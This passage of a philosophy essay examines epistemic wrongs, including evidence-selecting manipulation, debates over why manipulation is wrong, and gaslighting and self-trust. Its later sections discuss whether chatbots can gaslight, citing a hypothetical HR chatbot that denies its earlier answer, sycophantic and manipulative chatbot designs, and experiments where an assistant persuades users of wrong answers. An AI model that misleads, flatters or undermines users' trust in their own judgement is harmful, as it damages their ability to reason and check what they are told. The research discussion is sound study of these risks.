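Congdon argues that calling someone a knower already gives her an ethical standing. He adapts three kinds of recognition from the philosopher Axel Honneth to describe what she can expect. Epistemic love is the patience and encouragement people need to think well, such as waiting while a speaker looks for the right words. Epistemic esteem is for particular achievements, such as expertise, so some people deserve more of it than others. Epistemic respect is due to every knower equally and includes holding everyone to the same basic standards of reasoning.

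In Congdon's example, a man and a woman give conference papers on the philosopher Fichte and make the same flawed argument, but a listener notices the flaw only in the woman's paper. If the listener missed the man's error because a fire alarm went off during his paper, the mistake is probably innocent. If the listener missed it because of a sexist reverence for male scholars, the oversight is disrespectful to the woman.

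Ben also applies a double standard on route B. He read the fourth report, decided it was misleading and kept his belief, but he won't let Dana try to do the same. If he has medical training and she doesn't, he may be right that he reads reports better. That is a reason to esteem his judgement more highly, but it doesn't excuse him from answering to her. Congdon thinks two knowers can each ask the other for reasons, but Dana can't ask Ben why he dismisses a report she has never heard of. Congdon also cites Kant's duty to assume that another person's judgement "must yet contain some truth" and to look for that truth. If Ben did this, he would ask Dana what worried her, and might find that the report was about that.

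Recognition gives Dana a claim to be taken seriously. But every explanation leaves something out, and recognition is a vague guide to what Ben may omit.

In *The Right to Know* (2021), Lani Watson argues that people have epistemic rights, which are rights concerning goods such as information, knowledge and truth. One example would be a patient's right to her test results. But such a right holds against particular people. The clinic has to give the patient her results, while a stranger who has seen them usually doesn't. If Ben is Dana's doctor, she may well have a right to the fourth report. If he is only a friend, he didn't have to show her any reports, and it may seem strange that he could wrong her by showing her three.

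Ben's duty to Dana may be conditional. Nobody has to sell her a car, but anyone who does mustn't wind back the odometer. Similarly, Ben didn't have to go through the evidence with her, but once he offered to, he may have owed it to her not to select it secretly. She would then have a right either to a fair selection or to be told that it was one-sided, even if she had no right to the report.

The assurance view of testimony helps explain how an offer like Ben's could create a duty. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) both defend it. On this view, someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to rely on her, as well as giving you evidence. An example from the philosopher Paul Grice shows the difference. A man could learn that his wife is having an affair from a photograph,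 even if he came across it by accident. If someone instead draws him a picture of his wife with her lover, he has a reason to believe it only if he thinks the person who drew it is telling him something.

Critics such as Jennifer Lackey doubt that an assurance can justify a belief when the speaker is unreliable. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle what the speaker owes. An unreliable friend who promises to turn up has a duty to do so, even though his promise is poor evidence that he will.

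On route B, Ben can stand by every sentence he spoke, so any assurance he broke was about the evidence as a whole. He might have said "this is what the research shows", or let Dana think he was offering that. If he had said "here are three studies that convinced me", it would be harder to accuse him of breaking his word. This fits Breakey's condition that the hearer has no compelling reason to expect the persuader to hide anything. It also fits Patricia Greenspan's suggestion, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships.

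But suppose Ben removes the fourth report and posts the other three through Dana's letterbox in an unmarked envelope. He hasn't told her anything, so he hasn't assured her of anything. Her complaint seems weaker than before, since an anonymous envelope ought to make her suspicious. Still, if she found out, she could reasonably object that he had tried to manage what she thought without having to answer for it. Recognition, unlike assurance, can explain that objection.

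The same is true of route C. Ben's pictures would work even if he vouched for nothing, and he isn't withholding any information he had undertaken to show Dana. If he breaks a duty there, it must be because he tried to change her mind without engaging with her reasons.

### Wrongs that leave people no worse off

Ben could answer that Dana has gained, because she ends up with a true belief by either route. This would be a strong defence if wronging someone as a knower always meant making her worse off as a knower.

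Dunne and Kotsonis argue that a person can be wronged as a knower without being harmed. They imagine a woman from a marginalised group who injures her back in a car accident. The hospital's consultant, a white, heterosexual, middle-aged man, tells her that she needs spinal fusion. She believes such men should never be trusted, so she gives his opinion little weight and refuses the operation. Dunne and Kotsonis say she wrongs him as a giver of knowledge but doesn't harm him, because other people consult and believe him as before.

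In the other main example, George, a Canadian counsellor, offers to teach breathing techniques to Helen, who has anxiety attacks. Helen and her friends think that male counsellors trained outside Europe should rarely be trusted, so she ignores his advice. George is no worse off as a knower, and may even learn something about clients who resist change. His case is simpler than the consultant's, because the consultant's patient has a good reason to refuse as well as a bad one. She knows from living with scoliosis that the pain after a fusion wouldn't be worth it for her.

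Dunne and Kotsonis then change the consultant's story so that he benefits. The hospital's director hears how hard he tried to persuade the patient and promotes him to chief surgeon, and now people listen to him more than ever. Dunne and Kotsonis admit that this version is contrived, but it is the most like Dana's case, because the wrong leads to an improvement in the same respect in which the consultant was mistreated. If his promotion doesn't excuse the patient, Dana's true belief doesn't automatically excuse Ben.

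Dunne and Kotsonis argue against Miranda Fricker's account of epistemic injustice, which holds that degrading someone as a knower is itself the primary harm. On that account, the consultant is harmed however well his career goes. Dunne and Kotsonis reply that a harm has to leave someone worse off, so this only describes the wrong again. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "harm", and Dana doesn't need to take sides. If degrading treatment is a harm, Ben's true conclusion doesn't undo it, and if it isn't, he can wrong her without harming her.

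The examples show that Ben can't disprove a duty to Dana just by pointing to her true belief. They can't show that he has wronged her, because they all involve prejudice, which most people already consider wrong, and Dunne and Kotsonis limit their conclusions to epistemic injustice. For manipulation, someone still has to establish the duty.

It also wouldn't be enough for Dana to prove that she was worse off. A tutor who honestly fails a student's essay may shake his confidence without wronging him. Dunne and Kotsonis looked for cases within epistemic injustice where someone is harmed but not wronged, and found none. They considered Meera, who volunteers to speak for people of her nationality and finds that her audience no longer sees her as an individual, but concluded that she is still wronged. They attribute the lack of such cases to how Fricker defines the harms, so their finding doesn't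 apply to the tutor.

### Wronging someone by what one believes

Some philosophers think a belief can itself wrong a person. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine someone who has struggled with alcohol but has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a colleague spills wine on this person's sleeve. The person's spouse smells it and concludes that they have started drinking again. The spouse's evidence is fairly good, but the belief may still seem to call for an apology.

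In this case the complaint belongs to the person the belief is about, but in a case of manipulation it belongs to the person who holds the belief. Dana's belief is about a vaccine, which can't be wronged, so the complaint is Dana's.

But Ben also has beliefs about Dana, such as that she can't handle the fourth report. Berislav Marušić and Stephen White's *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with people as participants in a relationship and viewing them from outside, as things to predict or manage. If Ben thinks of Dana only as someone who will panic unless he controls what she reads, he has taken the outside view, and she may resent that even if he is right.

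But this would be a separate wrong. Ben could hand over the report even though he expects Dana to panic. He could also have great respect for her judgement and use the ugly pictures because he was in a hurry. Since it is controversial whether beliefs alone can wrong anyone, the case against Ben is stronger if it rests on what he did.

### Gibert's challenge

So far we have looked for a duty that Ben breaks by manipulating Dana. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation.

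Gibert argues against what she calls the Reasoning View. In her opening paragraphs, printed in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, she says most philosophers think they can explain why manipulation is wrong without mentioning any other wrong. They usually say that it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). Gibert thinks this view gives the wrong verdict on many cases and rests on the mistaken idea that manipulation is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously.

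W. Jared Parmer discusses her argument in detail in an unpublished reply. According to Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Gibert divides the Reasoning View into two versions. One objects to any influence on reasoning that isn't rational, and Gibert replies that this condemns far too much. The other objects to influence that makes someone's reasoning worse, and against this she offers examples such as these:

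- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that he will pay more for the sweaters and ties.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, hoping to win over the jury.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take foolish risks.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

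Each of them makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone, even slightly. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, for example.

She next compares two tactics in a business negotiation. She thinks a negotiator may play on an opponent's ego, but may not bring up sensitive information about him so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well. Both tactics worsen his reasoning, so that effect can't be what makes the second one wrong. The obvious difference is that the second also infringes another right, perhaps his right to privacy.

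Gibert generalises this into the Reductive View, which holds that manipulating people is wrong if and only if it affects their practical reasoning by some means besides giving them reasons, and in doing so infringes another of their rights against interference. It is wrong because of that infringement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights".

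Cohen reaches a related conclusion by a different argument in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He says that manipulation isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. His conception is broad, though, and includes soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly. Someone who defines manipulation more narrowly could accept his examples and still think that the narrower kind is always pro tanto wrong.

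Most of Gibert's examples concern choices, but the challenge also applies to the central argument, which concerns beliefs. The lawyer is trying to affect what the jurors believe, and being a family man doesn't make an expert more likely to be right about fingerprints. If the lawyer doesn't wrong the jurors even slightly, then people don't have a general claim that attempts to change their beliefs work through their reasons, and premise 1 is false.

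### Replies to Gibert

Parmer argues that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning it always needs a special justification. That justification can be an exception or an exemption. An exception outweighs a person's moral claim but leaves it in force. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save lives, for example, has acted rightly but may still owe an apology. With an exemption, the claim isn't in force at all, as when the person has forfeited it.

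This distinction gives Parmer a good answer about the hostage taker. The police can arrest him without owing him an apology, but nobody concludes from this that locking people up is fine by default. He has forfeited his claim not to be locked up, and he may also have forfeited his claim not to be manipulated. So the lack of an apology doesn't prove that he never had that claim.

Parmer also doubts that Gibert's other examples are as innocent as she thinks. Some writers on negotiation reject tactics like these and want the parties to look for an agreement that suits both. Judges in the United States can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. Sports officials penalise some kinds of gamesmanship, and spectators criticise others as unfair. These disputes weaken Gibert's examples, though someone can object to one tactic, such as diving in football, without objecting to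 another, such as a witness being charming.

When the tactics are permissible, Parmer thinks conventions can explain why. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is fine by default. Competitive conventions can also serve a common good. For example, some legal scholars argue that if lawyers needn't disclose damaging evidence, they will investigate more thoroughly, because what they find is less likely to hurt their case. The trial may then rest on more evidence, even though each side chooses what to present. Parmer doesn't say whether this argument is sound, but it shows how a practice could permit something that would normally be wrong.

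Gibert anticipates this reply and objects that if people who enter a negotiation permit others to worsen their reasoning, then any way of worsening it should be allowed, including shaming them with private information. She asks why they would permit only the tactics that infringe no other right. Parmer answers that permissions are normally limited in this way. If I let you into my house, you aren't trespassing, but I can still complain if you destroy my property. Similarly, the shamed negotiator can still complain that his privacy was violated, though not that he was manipulated.

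This answer works for people who chose to take part. It is less convincing for jurors, whom the law compels to attend, and for a customer who only came to buy a sweater, since neither seems to have forfeited anything by participating. Parmer may have to say that a justified convention can limit people's claims without their agreement, and he would then need to explain which conventions can do that.

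Even if they can, Ben gains nothing from it, because he and Dana aren't in a contest and nobody else in their conversation has the job of finding the fourth report.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the Reductive View need to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes some right, and to give independent reasons for thinking that the right exists. Parmer presses both points with one of Gibert's own examples. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert introduces this right only when she needs it, without a general theory of rights against interference.

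He adds that people constantly complain about manipulation as such, so Gibert should explain why they so often misidentify their grievance. This objection seems weaker, because "manipulative" might be a summary like "unfair", which people also use in complaints when they could say more exactly what was wrong.

Another of Gibert's critics, Massimo Renzo, thinks manipulation is wrong in its own distinct way. In a talk summarised in NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, he accepts that it may involve deception or coercive techniques but says it can't be reduced to either. He argues that it interferes in a distinctive way with how autonomous agents exercise their agency. According to the encyclopedia, he says in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) that manipulators exploit their targets' ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off, using other people's agency for their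 own ends.

Renzo is writing about action, but this also describes route B well. Ben needs Dana to reason correctly from the three reports to reach the conclusion he has chosen. He might object that she wants the truth too, so he is serving her ends as much as his own. Renzo considers manipulation for the target's own good and replies that the manipulator still imposes an end, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue her goals. Gibert could respond that the basketball player also uses her opponent's agency for her own purposes, and ask whether she wrongs him too. Renzo's account therefore needs something like Parmer's conventions to deal with games.

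### Finding an independent right

A defender of the central argument could accept Gibert's view and say that manipulating Dana infringes her right to form her beliefs without manipulation. But this wouldn't explain why manipulating her is wrong, because it only says that she has a right against it. The Reductive View also rules this answer out, because it requires the manipulation to infringe some other right.

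We must be able to state an independent right without mentioning manipulation, and we need some reason to believe in it besides the cases it is meant to explain. It also helps if the right protects people against things that aren't manipulation. Privacy easily meets these requirements, because someone who secretly reads another person's diary infringes it without trying to influence anyone.

One candidate comes from Douglas (2026), who argues in *Protecting Minds* that people have a right against interference with their minds, much as they do with their bodies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), this right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Douglas defends the right by appealing to cases and to the idea that people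 own themselves.

This right is distinct from a right against manipulation. It would presumably apply to someone who secretly gave Dana a drug that changed her beliefs, and the argument from self-ownership doesn't depend on any view about persuasion. The appeal to cases gives the right less independence, since Gibert could answer with her charismatic witness. The right would cover route C if the change in Dana's belief is significant, because her reaction to the pictures has nothing to do with whether the vaccine is safe. It wouldn't cover route B, where she responds to the reports as she should.

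The right not to be misled does better on route B. We also have reasons apart from manipulation to believe in it, since it helps explain what is wrong with ordinary lies and altered odometers. Ben's case differs importantly from Molly's because he wants Dana to reach a true conclusion, while Molly wants Tom to reach a false one. But Ben's plan also depends on a false belief, since Dana must think he has shown her all the important evidence he knows of. He therefore misleads her about the evidence, though not about the vaccine. On route C, he might not mislead her about anything.

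If this is right, the two routes infringe different rights, as we would expect if Gibert is correct that manipulation has no single wrong of its own. We would then have to replace Premise 1 with narrower rights, such as a right not to be misled about the evidence and a right not to have one's beliefs changed in ways that ignore it. Dana would still hold either right as someone who forms beliefs on evidence, so Ben could still wrong her as a knower. But the conclusion would no longer cover every case of manipulation, because a charming witness might change a juror's mind slightly, without misleading him, and infringe neither right.

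One could reply that the two rights both come from the respect that Congdon thinks every knower deserves. This would explain why they seem to belong together, and Gibert could accept it. She allows that rights against interference may be grounded in people's capacity for autonomous action, but denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Similarly, Dana could have both rights because she deserves respect as a knower, without having a further right against manipulation in general.

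## Recognising gaslighting and damage to self-trust

On route D, Ben wins Dana over by attacking her confidence in her own judgement. If her judgement is better than he makes out, he infringes her right not to be misled, but that description seems to understate what he does. Misleading Dana about her own judgement affects everything she uses it for, rather than giving her a single false belief about, say, a vaccine.

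Gaslighting is getting someone to doubt their own ability to perceive, remember or judge. It damages their epistemic self-trust, which is their reliance on those abilities.

### How gaslighting works

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938) and the film that followed in 1944. Andrew Spear's *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2019) describes the film's plot. Gregory has murdered Paula's aunt for her jewels. He marries Paula and persuades her to move into the aunt's old house. He thinks the jewels are in the attic, and he often pretends to go out on business so that he can search for them. When he turns up the gas in the attic, the lights dim in the rest of the house. Paula sees them dim and hears footsteps overhead.

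Gregory's method has four steps.

1. **He contradicts her.** He says she is imagining the lights and the footsteps.
2. **He gives her a reason to distrust herself.** He suggests that she is overtired and that her memory is failing. He also arranges for things to go missing and then confronts her about them. She can't remember taking them, which seems to prove his point.
3. **He cuts her off from other checks.** Other people also see the apparent evidence that she steals and hides things, so they are no help to her.
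4. **He offers himself as the authority.** If she can't tell what is going on in the house, she had better ask her husband.

Gaslighters don't always take all of these steps, or in this order. *Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli 2023) describes several strategies that reinforce one another and gradually insulate the victim. An ordinary liar needs only the first step. If Gregory had only denied that the lights dimmed, Paula could have weighed his word against what she saw, but the second step makes her trust what she saw less.

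### What a loss of self-trust does

Spear defines self-trust as, roughly, the belief, which may be tacit, that one's faculties aim at the truth and work properly, and that one generally interprets their output correctly. He follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in thinking it rational to start out with self-trust, even though nobody can prove that their own faculties are reliable without using them. But people can get evidence against trusting themselves, for instance if their memories keep contradicting each other.

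Suppose Paula remembers that the lights dimmed last night and has no other evidence. If she thinks her memory is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this, she should be 90% confident that they dimmed. If Gregory convinces her that it is right only 55% of the time, she should be only 55% confident, even though the memory itself hasn't changed.

Now Gregory denies that the lights dimmed. Suppose Paula thinks he is right 80% of the time and that his mistakes are independent of hers. His denial then divides her odds that the lights dimmed by 4.

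| How often Paula thinks her memory is right | Her confidence that the lights dimmed | Her confidence after Gregory denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 69% |
| 55% | 55% | about 23% |

In the first row, she still believes her memory after the man's denial, though less firmly. In the second row, the same denial changes her mind.

The damage also outlasts the belief about the lights. If a neighbour tells Paula that the lights did dim, she can correct that belief, but she may still be only 55% confident in her other memories. Looking again doesn't help much. If she thinks each look has a 55% chance of being right, she would need eleven independent looks, all with the same result, to be as confident as one look used to make her.

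Outside checks work much faster. Suppose Paula compares ten of her memories with a reliable diary and finds that nine were right. That result is about 19 times as likely if her memory is right 90% of the time as if it is right 55% of the time. In an afternoon, she could repair much of the damage Gregory has done to her trust in her memory, so he has a strong motive to keep her away from anyone or anything that could confirm her memories. In the play, the wife recovers with the help of a police detective.

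Real victims don't express how much they trust their memory as a percentage, and the figures don't show how frightening the experience is. *From Doubt to Despair* distinguishes ordinary self-doubt from doubt that can lead to despair and the feeling of losing one's mind.

Spear adds that global self-doubt undermines practical decisions. If Paula accepts that her grasp of her situation is badly defective, she can't rely on her judgement that the marriage is worth saving, or that she would be safer leaving.

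### Threats and evidence

Kate Abramson argued in a 2014 paper that gaslighters can't tolerate even the possibility that certain people disagree with them. The gaslighter therefore tries, perhaps unconsciously, to leave his victim with no standpoint from which to disagree. Spear calls Abramson's paper the most thorough analysis of gaslighting up to then.

One of her main examples is from the film *Pat and Mike* (1952). Pat is a golfer whose fiancé, Collier, wants her to give up her career and marry him. After she narrowly loses a tournament, he suggests that she has worked long enough and should let him take charge. She says she needs time to think it over. He tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

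Collier offers no evidence that Pat can't run her own life. Abramson says he is demanding that Pat see things his way, and that her motive for agreeing comes from his implied threat to withdraw from her. Abramson concludes that it is a mistake to focus on how much credibility people give each other. Bagnoli also denies that gaslighting is an epistemic wrong and describes it as a form of domination.

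If Abramson and Bagnoli are right, gaslighting is a poor model for wronging someone as a knower. Spear replies that Gregory does use evidence, even though he fabricated it, and that it would be odd to conclude from this that he wasn't gaslighting Paula. He also argues that every gaslighter implicitly claims to see the situation better than his victim does. If Pat thought Collier was a poor judge of her abilities, he might still pressure her into giving up golf, but he couldn't make her believe she was incompetent.

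Spear's argument is convincing because a gaslighter wants to change what his victim believes about herself, and pressure alone is a poor way to change beliefs. The fear of losing Collier might at most stop Pat from thinking clearly about whether to trust him. This is compatible with the claim that gaslighting is domination, since one person can dominate another by attacking her as a knower.

### Gaslighting without meaning to

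Abramson also gives the example of a philosophy student who told her fellow students that she felt ostracised because of her gender. They asked for examples, then argued that she had misinterpreted or overreacted to each one. The story doesn't include their motives. They may have enjoyed arguing, or even thought they were reassuring her.

Rachel McKinnon, whom the Prindle Institute interviewed about her work on allies, focuses on a subtle and often unintentional kind of gaslighting. In her main example, a trans woman tells a colleague that another colleague keeps calling her "he". The first colleague, who considers herself an ally, replies that the woman must have misheard because she was expecting to hear "he", and that the man has won a diversity award. McKinnon classes this as testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. She also thinks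 the reply betrays the trust that led the woman to ask an ally for support.

Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky divides gaslighting according to what the target comes to doubt. In first-order gaslighting, two people share a concept but disagree about whether it applies. A manager might agree with an employee about what harassment is but insist that she misread a particular remark. In second-order gaslighting, they disagree about which concept to use. The manager might say that "harassment" is the wrong word for anything that happens in their office and that she should call it banter. She may then doubt the concept itself and her judgement of every earlier incident she used it to understand. Podosky thinks second-order gaslighting is often unintentional.

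Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, builds his definition around the choice the target faces. When the husband in the play tells his wife that she can't trust what she sees, she can believe him and conclude that something is badly wrong with her mind. Or she can refuse to believe him and probably lose her marriage. On the original version of this account, a speaker gaslights a hearer by telling her something if and only if four conditions hold:

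1. He tells her intentionally.
2. She knows, and he could know, that if it is true, she has good reason to think she lacks basic competence at forming some kind of belief.
3. He doesn't know that it is true, and he doesn't know that she lacks this competence.
4. She gives his word significant weight.

The first condition requires him to intend only to say what he says. He needn't intend to make her doubt herself.

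Scott Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, raises a problem for the idea that gaslighting must make someone doubt a basic competence. In his version of the student's story, her peers know she is right, but they tell her that women can't do the advanced statistics needed to interpret her examples. She starts to wonder whether they have a point. This looks like gaslighting, though advanced statistics is hardly a basic competence.

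Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, accepts the example and drops the word from his definition. He had included it to keep ordinary disagreements from counting as gaslighting, but he now thinks the rest of the definition rules them out. A palaeontologist who tells a colleague that her theory about the dinosaurs is implausible gives her little reason to doubt her competence, because good palaeontologists are often wrong. But if someone is looking at a large yellow vase in good light and you try to convince her that it is blue, you are gaslighting her, because people with working eyesight don't make that mistake even once. Kirk-Giannini leaves open how strong the challenge to someone's competence has to be to count as gaslighting.

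Abramson has resisted this broadening. *On Gaslighting* (Abramson 2024) treats gaslighting as a distinctive moral phenomenon. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, she thinks people have stretched the word to cover dismissing, shaming and betraying others, and she rejects the idea that social structures can gaslight anyone. *Are you gaslighting me?* adds a practical reason for caution: people who have been gaslit may start to hear any challenge as more gaslighting.

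Intention matters less for self-trust than for blame, where it matters a great deal, since Gregory is a much worse person than the ally. A target who concludes that she can't recognise an insult has lost the same trust in her own judgement whether her colleague meant to undermine her or spoke carelessly. Kirk-Giannini suggests that before challenging people's accounts of their own experience, we should ask whether we are in a position to know better than they do what happened to them.

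### Whether the victim's doubt is reasonable

Abramson's account suggests that the victim's self-doubt is a response to pressure. McKinnon thinks that members of a marginalised group are usually better placed than their allies to recognise harassment, which suggests that they would often be right to keep trusting themselves. Spear thinks that whether victims would be right to do so depends on the evidence they have.

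Some philosophers think you should become less confident when someone who seems as well informed and clever as you disagrees with you, and others think you may stand firm. Spear says that a victim of gaslighting faces an unusual version of this problem, because the disagreement is about whether she can think straight. She can't settle it by thinking harder without relying on the abilities in dispute.

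He proposes that, in such cases, people should accept that their judgement is broadly unreliable only on the basis of evidence. Under this norm, Pat shouldn't decide that she is incompetent in order to keep Collier. The norm applies to general self-trust, so people can still defer on particular subjects, such as medicine or arithmetic.

By this standard Paula's doubt may be reasonable, because a husband she trusts and a series of missing objects she can't explain both point to a fault in her memory. Gregory wrongs her by using her ability to respond to evidence, much as Ben does when he hides the fourth report on route B, and a sufficiently careful gaslighter could do this to anyone.

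Spear also cites Robert Pasnau's view that self-trust is valuable in itself, and that people may therefore sometimes give their own view extra weight even when the evidence is evenly balanced. This would help Paula keep trusting her own judgment, but it would also help a confused person ignore a correct diagnosis. Spear doesn't take it as permission to dismiss evidence regardless of how much there is.

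Spear's norm implies that a victim who gives in may bear some responsibility for it, which some readers will dislike. This applies only if she had good enough reasons to keep trusting herself and was psychologically able to recognise them. Spear thinks many victims don't meet these conditions, and he insists that the gaslighter is no less responsible when they do. One could add that people don't usually decide to lose confidence in themselves. The norm is more useful as advice, because a victim who follows it will ask for evidence. If a man answers "you're crazy" whenever she asks for an example, she has a reason to trust him less.

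### Judging route D

Ben tells Dana that she is too anxious to judge evidence, which challenges her competence as directly as the remark about women and statistics does in Hill's example. Dana gives Ben's word a lot of weight, since she adopts his opinion. On Kirk-Giannini's account, then, Ben gaslights her unless he knows that what he says about her is true.

He does know that the vaccine is safe, but the definition concerns what he knows about Dana's judgement. If he had only told her that she was wrong about the vaccine, he would have been disagreeing with her without implying that her judgement was poor, because sensible people often make mistakes about medical evidence. Instead he gave her a general reason to discount her own thinking, and his being right about the vaccine doesn't make that reason any better.

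Abramson might not count route D as a central case of gaslighting. Ben wants Dana to believe one true thing about a vaccine, and he may be happy for her to disagree with him about everything else. His method resembles the gaslighter's more than his aim does. But he can't easily limit its effects to vaccines, because Dana weighs evidence about many other things too.

Suppose Dana is right about 90% of everyday yes-or-no questions and Ben is right about 80%, with independent mistakes. In a hundred questions they will disagree on about 26, and Dana will be right on 18 of those. If Ben has led her to think she is right only 55% of the time, and she correctly thinks he is right 80% of the time, she will side with him whenever they disagree. She will then get 80 questions right instead of 90, so Ben has caused ten more mistakes in correcting one false belief. In practice she might defer to him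 on only a few subjects, and one false belief about a vaccine can be more dangerous than ten about where she left her keys. But Ben can't justify what he did by the corrected belief alone.

Dana's case would be different if her judgement really were impaired. Spear describes a close friend who warns someone that she has been misremembering things and may be developing Alzheimer's disease. If doctors give the same diagnosis, and her family can remind her of particular incidents, she has good reason to trust her memory less, though only as far as the evidence of impairment supports. If she thinks her memory is right 90% of the time and it is now right only 55% of the time, lowering her estimate to 55% makes it accurate. Gaslighting does damage by pushing a person's self-trust below the level her abilities justify.

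Ben could also give Dana an honest warning. Suppose she has twice panicked over a medical headline and later agreed that she had misread it. He could remind her of those occasions, say he thinks it may be happening again, and suggest that she go through the trial data with a pharmacist or look at them when she is calmer. This would probably lower her confidence, and it might hurt, but she could check what he said against her own experience. He would be questioning how she reads medical headlines rather than her judgement in general, and he would be sending her to someone other than himself.

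Even a true warning can be unfair if Ben uses it selectively. He might know that Dana misreads headlines when she is anxious but is very good at reading tables of data. If he mentions only the first fact to keep her away from the tables, he isn't gaslighting her on Kirk-Giannini's definition, as long as he knows that everything he tells her is true. His fault is closer to the one on route B, because he has selected the evidence about her.

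### Whether a chatbot can gaslight

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of machine gaslighting. An employee asks a company's human resources chatbot about a holiday, and the chatbot replies that the company has approved it. Later the chatbot denies having said so. An employee in this position might start to wonder whether the first conversation took place.

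In *Communicative Gaslighting* (2024), Lucy McDonald uses the title phrase to mean intentionally misrepresenting what somebody said. The chatbot's denial has the same form, but it may occur only because the chatbot can no longer access the earlier conversation. That wouldn't be gaslighting on Abramson's account, since nothing in the example suggests that the chatbot aims to leave the employee unable to disagree.

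Kirk-Giannini's account is harder to apply. The denial strongly challenges the employee's memory, because someone who clearly remembers reading an approval has reason to worry if no such message existed. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it knows nothing and so automatically meets the third condition too. But the definition requires the speaker to communicate intentionally, and whether a chatbot can do this is disputed. The dilemma may also be milder, because an employee can decide that the software has a fault, while the wife in the play can reject her husband's word only by risking her marriage.

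A user can also reread the conversation if it was saved. A transcript is the kind of outside check that a gaslighter tries to remove, so her self-trust is at greater risk if the conversation was spoken or if the company keeps the only record. Designers can therefore do a good deal to protect users by giving them a record of their conversations, without settling whether machines have intentions.

Machine-learning researchers also use "gaslighting" to describe users contradicting a model. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. After users rejected their answers, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from about 66% to 24%, while Gemini-3-Pro's fell from about 67% to 61%. These figures measure how easily a model gives way, not people's trust in themselves.

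### Users' confidence after a chatbot contradicts them

Several recent experiments measured how people respond when an AI system disagrees with them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses. Participants then heard a synthetic voice give a recommendation and a short explanation, which the researchers had written in advance. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the recommendation contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. When they kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction, their confidence fell by an average of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

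The drop was small and may have been reasonable, because the participants were laypeople judging unfamiliar symptoms and the explanation gave them something to consider. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell whether people became less confident than they should have been.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with right answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants chose between two answers, discussed some of the questions with an assistant, and then answered again. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback, and 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

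The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, although their average confidence was 64%. Participants had some reason to doubt themselves, but no good reason to prefer an assistant that was always wrong. The effect of feedback fits the example of Paula and the diary, since people cope much better with a misleading adviser when they have another way to find out the truth.

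*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examines how users respond to manipulative chatbot designs. A few participants didn't object to odd behaviour because they already distrusted their own judgement or trusted the system too much. One, who rated their understanding of AI as very low, said they would assume the AI was right when it flattered them. (Sycophancy, in which a system agrees with or flatters its users, tends to inflate confidence.) Low self-trust may therefore be both a cause and a result of a chatbot's influence.

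None of these experiments measured whether people came to trust their judgement less in general. A participant who gives up an answer about physics may still trust her own memory. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. Participants who saw how confident an AI system was tended to move their own confidence towards the same level, and the shift persisted in tasks they later did alone. It didn't depend on how accurate they were, and immediate feedback on their answers reduced it.

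Those participants saw the system's confidence level, though, and nobody attacked their competence. A direct test of machine gaslighting would have a chatbot repeatedly contradict people about things they had seen or read, and tell some of them that their memory was at fault. Some days later, everyone would answer new questions alone. If the people whose memory was blamed were less confident than the others but just as accurate, the chatbot would have damaged their self-trust. The researchers would then have to tell them what had happened and show them how accurate their memories had been.

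## Testing for testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

McKinnon classed the ally's reply to the trans woman as a testimonial injustice because prejudice led the ally to doubt her. Ben shows no obvious prejudice against Dana. He may still have wronged her, but whether he did her an injustice depends on what counts as an injustice.

### Tom Robinson and Carmita Wood

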